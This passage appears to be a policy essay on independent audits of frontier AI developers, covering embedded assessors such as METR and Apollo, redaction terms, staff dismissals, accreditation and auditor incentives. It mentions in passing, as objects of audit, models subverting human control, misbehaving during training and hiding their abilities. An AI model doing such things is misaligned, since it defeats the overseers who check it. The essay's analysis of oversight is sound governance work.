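Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring auditors who were more honest.

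Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with emissions falling by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases.

The experiment tested the four features together, so it is strong evidence that the combination worked, but it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the fee or the repeat checks.

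### What would carry over to AI

A central pool would be easy to copy. A government or industry body could charge developers a levy and pay auditors from it, so no auditor would lose income from a developer by giving it a bad report.

Random assignment needs several auditors who can do the same job. Measuring smoke is a standard skill, but very few organisations can look for hidden misbehaviour in a frontier model's training, and some of them already work closely with one of the developers. It matters most that the developer doesn't choose its own auditor, so an outside body could still draw lots among the qualified candidates or choose one itself.

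Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. In Gujarat, a second technician could go back to the same chimney. Another team can likewise recheck some claims about AI by rerunning a test, recounting the incidents in a log or comparing the deployed model with the tested one. But no repeat check can confirm an auditor's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is low, and two honest auditors may disagree about it. An overseer that paid for accuracy could reward only the measurable parts of the work, and auditors might then neglect the judgements that matter more.

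Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant that an honest auditor reported. An honest AI audit would have a comparable effect only if a bad finding had consequences for the developer. For example, a rule could require the developer to apply the next tier's safeguards until it resolved the dispute.

### The embedded assessors of late 2026

Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside a developer's offices with access to some of its internal systems. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such assessors and give them roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work, and OpenAI followed in November with its four agreements.

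The published terms differ a good deal. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes METR's terms at Anthropic. For OpenAI, the fullest accounts are Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the terms for the other assessors.

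| Assessor and host | Scope | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people study risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories set in advance; METR can say whether a redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months studying whether models subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
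| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring, agreed provisionally | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes findings as it goes |

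Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous. METR's team has company laptops, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can redact certain categories of information, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

According to METR, Anthropic had a broader right to redact the assessment of research speed that METR published on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended heavily on the missing material.

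Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. Accounting rules restrict such business ties between auditors and their clients.

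The restrictions on Transluce at OpenAI are especially relevant to risk classification. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it, and the public knows least about internal models. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce does have some useful protections. It will report which requests OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

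These terms are still better than some earlier ones, because a company that can only request redactions has much less control than one that must approve the whole text. METR (2026) disclosed that when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published.

Delaying an auditor's report can matter as much as redacting it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit. It is harder to defend for a finding that a model is in the wrong tier, because customers may be using the model in the meantime. Apollo Research's project will last about 17 weeks, longer than the gap between the first Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so its reports could concern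 models that OpenAI has already replaced.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published before either company announced its terms, recommended continuous assessment, detailed reports at least quarterly, and a clear way to escalate concerns. It also recommended that assessors cover models' alignment, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and those agents' permissions and security controls. OpenAI's agreements touch on the first two of these areas but are mostly for short projects. NPR quotes OpenAI as saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

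### How independent is METR?

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the work. It is funded by donations, and says it can't accept gifts from frontier developers' employees or at their direction. But it uses a large amount of free access to the companies' models. It can't do this kind of research without that access, so it depends on the developers more for access than for money.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to decline the job.

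Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish. Even legal authority doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, and the Federal Reserve concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make it fix the problems.

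The social ties are harder to assess. METR has sharply criticised Anthropic's risk reports, but friendship could also affect which questions a reviewer thinks to ask, and readers can't tell that from published criticism. Stricter rules on these ties would help, but they would also exclude some expertise, because the people who know most about frontier models often know each other.

Influence is also becoming concentrated in METR. It works inside two rival developers, has a contract to advise the EU's AI Office, and first proposed the kind of safety framework that developers now use. If METR overlooks a danger, several institutions that seem to check each other may all overlook it. A second group with different funding and methods would be worth having even if it were somewhat less skilled.

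Developers have reasons to want a respected assessor. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion and gave its safety measures a lot of space in its investor presentation. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep METR, since an assessor's public departure would be embarrassing, but also a reason to prefer assessors whose reports don't frighten investors.

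Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its main task at OpenAI is to help the company's researchers improve training, and Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire later had to judge the safety of that training, it would partly be judging its own advice.

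### Contact with staff and the dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors learn a lot by talking to employees, who know which tests went badly and which documents to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

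Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. A rule like this is sensible because employees may be mistaken, but it lets OpenAI decline to attest to something true. If Apollo couldn't confirm the information itself, it could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

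These rules followed a dispute over employees' contact with an outside evaluator. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

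The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who embarrass it. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to know what the researchers told METR, what the policy said at the time and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

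Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors. OpenAI could reduce this effect with a written rule listing what staff may always discuss with an assessor, and a way for them to do so without a manager knowing. The rule would also protect OpenAI, which could point to a clear limit if someone crossed it.

### An accord without rules for auditors

The White House accord commits six companies to outside assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could meet this commitment with a thorough examination and another with a narrow review by a firm that had helped design its controls, and customers might not be able to tell the difference.

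*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut on price by careless ones. If buyers can't judge quality and need only a favourable report, the cheapest auditor will tend to win.

Both critics have a commercial interest in who qualifies as an auditor. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance, and strict rules on qualifications would probably favour established firms like hers and A-LIGN over small research groups. Anyone can check that the accord leaves these terms undefined, so their argument doesn't depend on their motives. Their interest matters more in judging the remedy they propose. Experience with security certificates helps a firm check whether a company follows its procedures, but it doesn't qualify the firm to judge whether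 a model is hiding its abilities. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals can cover everything alone.

### Accreditation, oversight, pooled funding and rotation

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. An organisation could then qualify to test a model's knowledge of biology without also qualifying to audit a data centre's security. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, and require a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage's colleagues include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the certification company UL Solutions, so auditors helped write this proposal for their own profession.

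Accreditation needs someone to enforce it. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. In 2023, the accounting board's staff concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits they inspected. The staff choose many audits because they are risky, so the figure overstates the usual rate, but it still shows that two decades of supervision have not made auditing reliable.

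A government that approves the standards could misuse them, for example by removing an auditor that had criticised a favoured company. Requiring the overseer to publish its reasons for revoking accreditation, and giving the auditor a right to appeal to a court, could make this harder.

Suppose an auditor makes $400,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. A critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points. Ignoring interest, the auditor's expected loss from issuing that report is 0.3 × 5 × $400,000, or $600,000. If rotation means that only one year remains, the expected loss falls to $120,000. If an outside body assigns the auditor and pays it from a pool, this loss disappears.

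Now suppose an overseer rechecks one audit in five, and an auditor caught writing a lenient report loses $1 million in future business. If the overseer detects every lenient report it rechecks, the expected penalty for leniency is $200,000. That outweighs the $120,000 but not the $600,000, so rechecks would keep a purely self-interested auditor honest only if rotation had already shortened the contract. If the overseer detects only half of the lenient reports it rechecks, the expected penalty falls to $100,000, which is too small in either case. The lack of a measurable outcome does the most harm here, because an overseer often couldn't prove that a judgement about AI risk was lenient.

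Rotating auditors also means losing their knowledge of the developer. METR's reviews of Anthropic drew on experience with several generations of its models, and a newcomer would need months to catch up. As a compromise, American accounting rules let the audit firm stay but require the partner who leads the audit to change every five years. With so few qualified organisations in AI, replacing the lead assessor is more realistic than replacing the whole team.

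Pooled funding could ease the shortage of experts if it paid well enough to attract people from the developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. Assessors who work unpaid avoid one conflict of interest, but only groups with generous donors can afford to do this, and those donors have interests of their own.

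If each of the accord's six signatories had a $5 million audit every year, a levy would have to raise only $30 million a year. Paying for the same audit could ruin a smaller company, so the levy could rise with revenue.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A standard has to be specific enough for an overseer to enforce, and companies soon learn to satisfy whatever it specifies. An auditor might confirm that a safety committee met every month without checking whether it ever changed a decision. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria and widen an audit when they find something unexpected. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise evaluations around trying to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. This gives an auditor a reason to look for evidence against the developer, but it works only if the developer has made a claim specific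 enough to be proved false.
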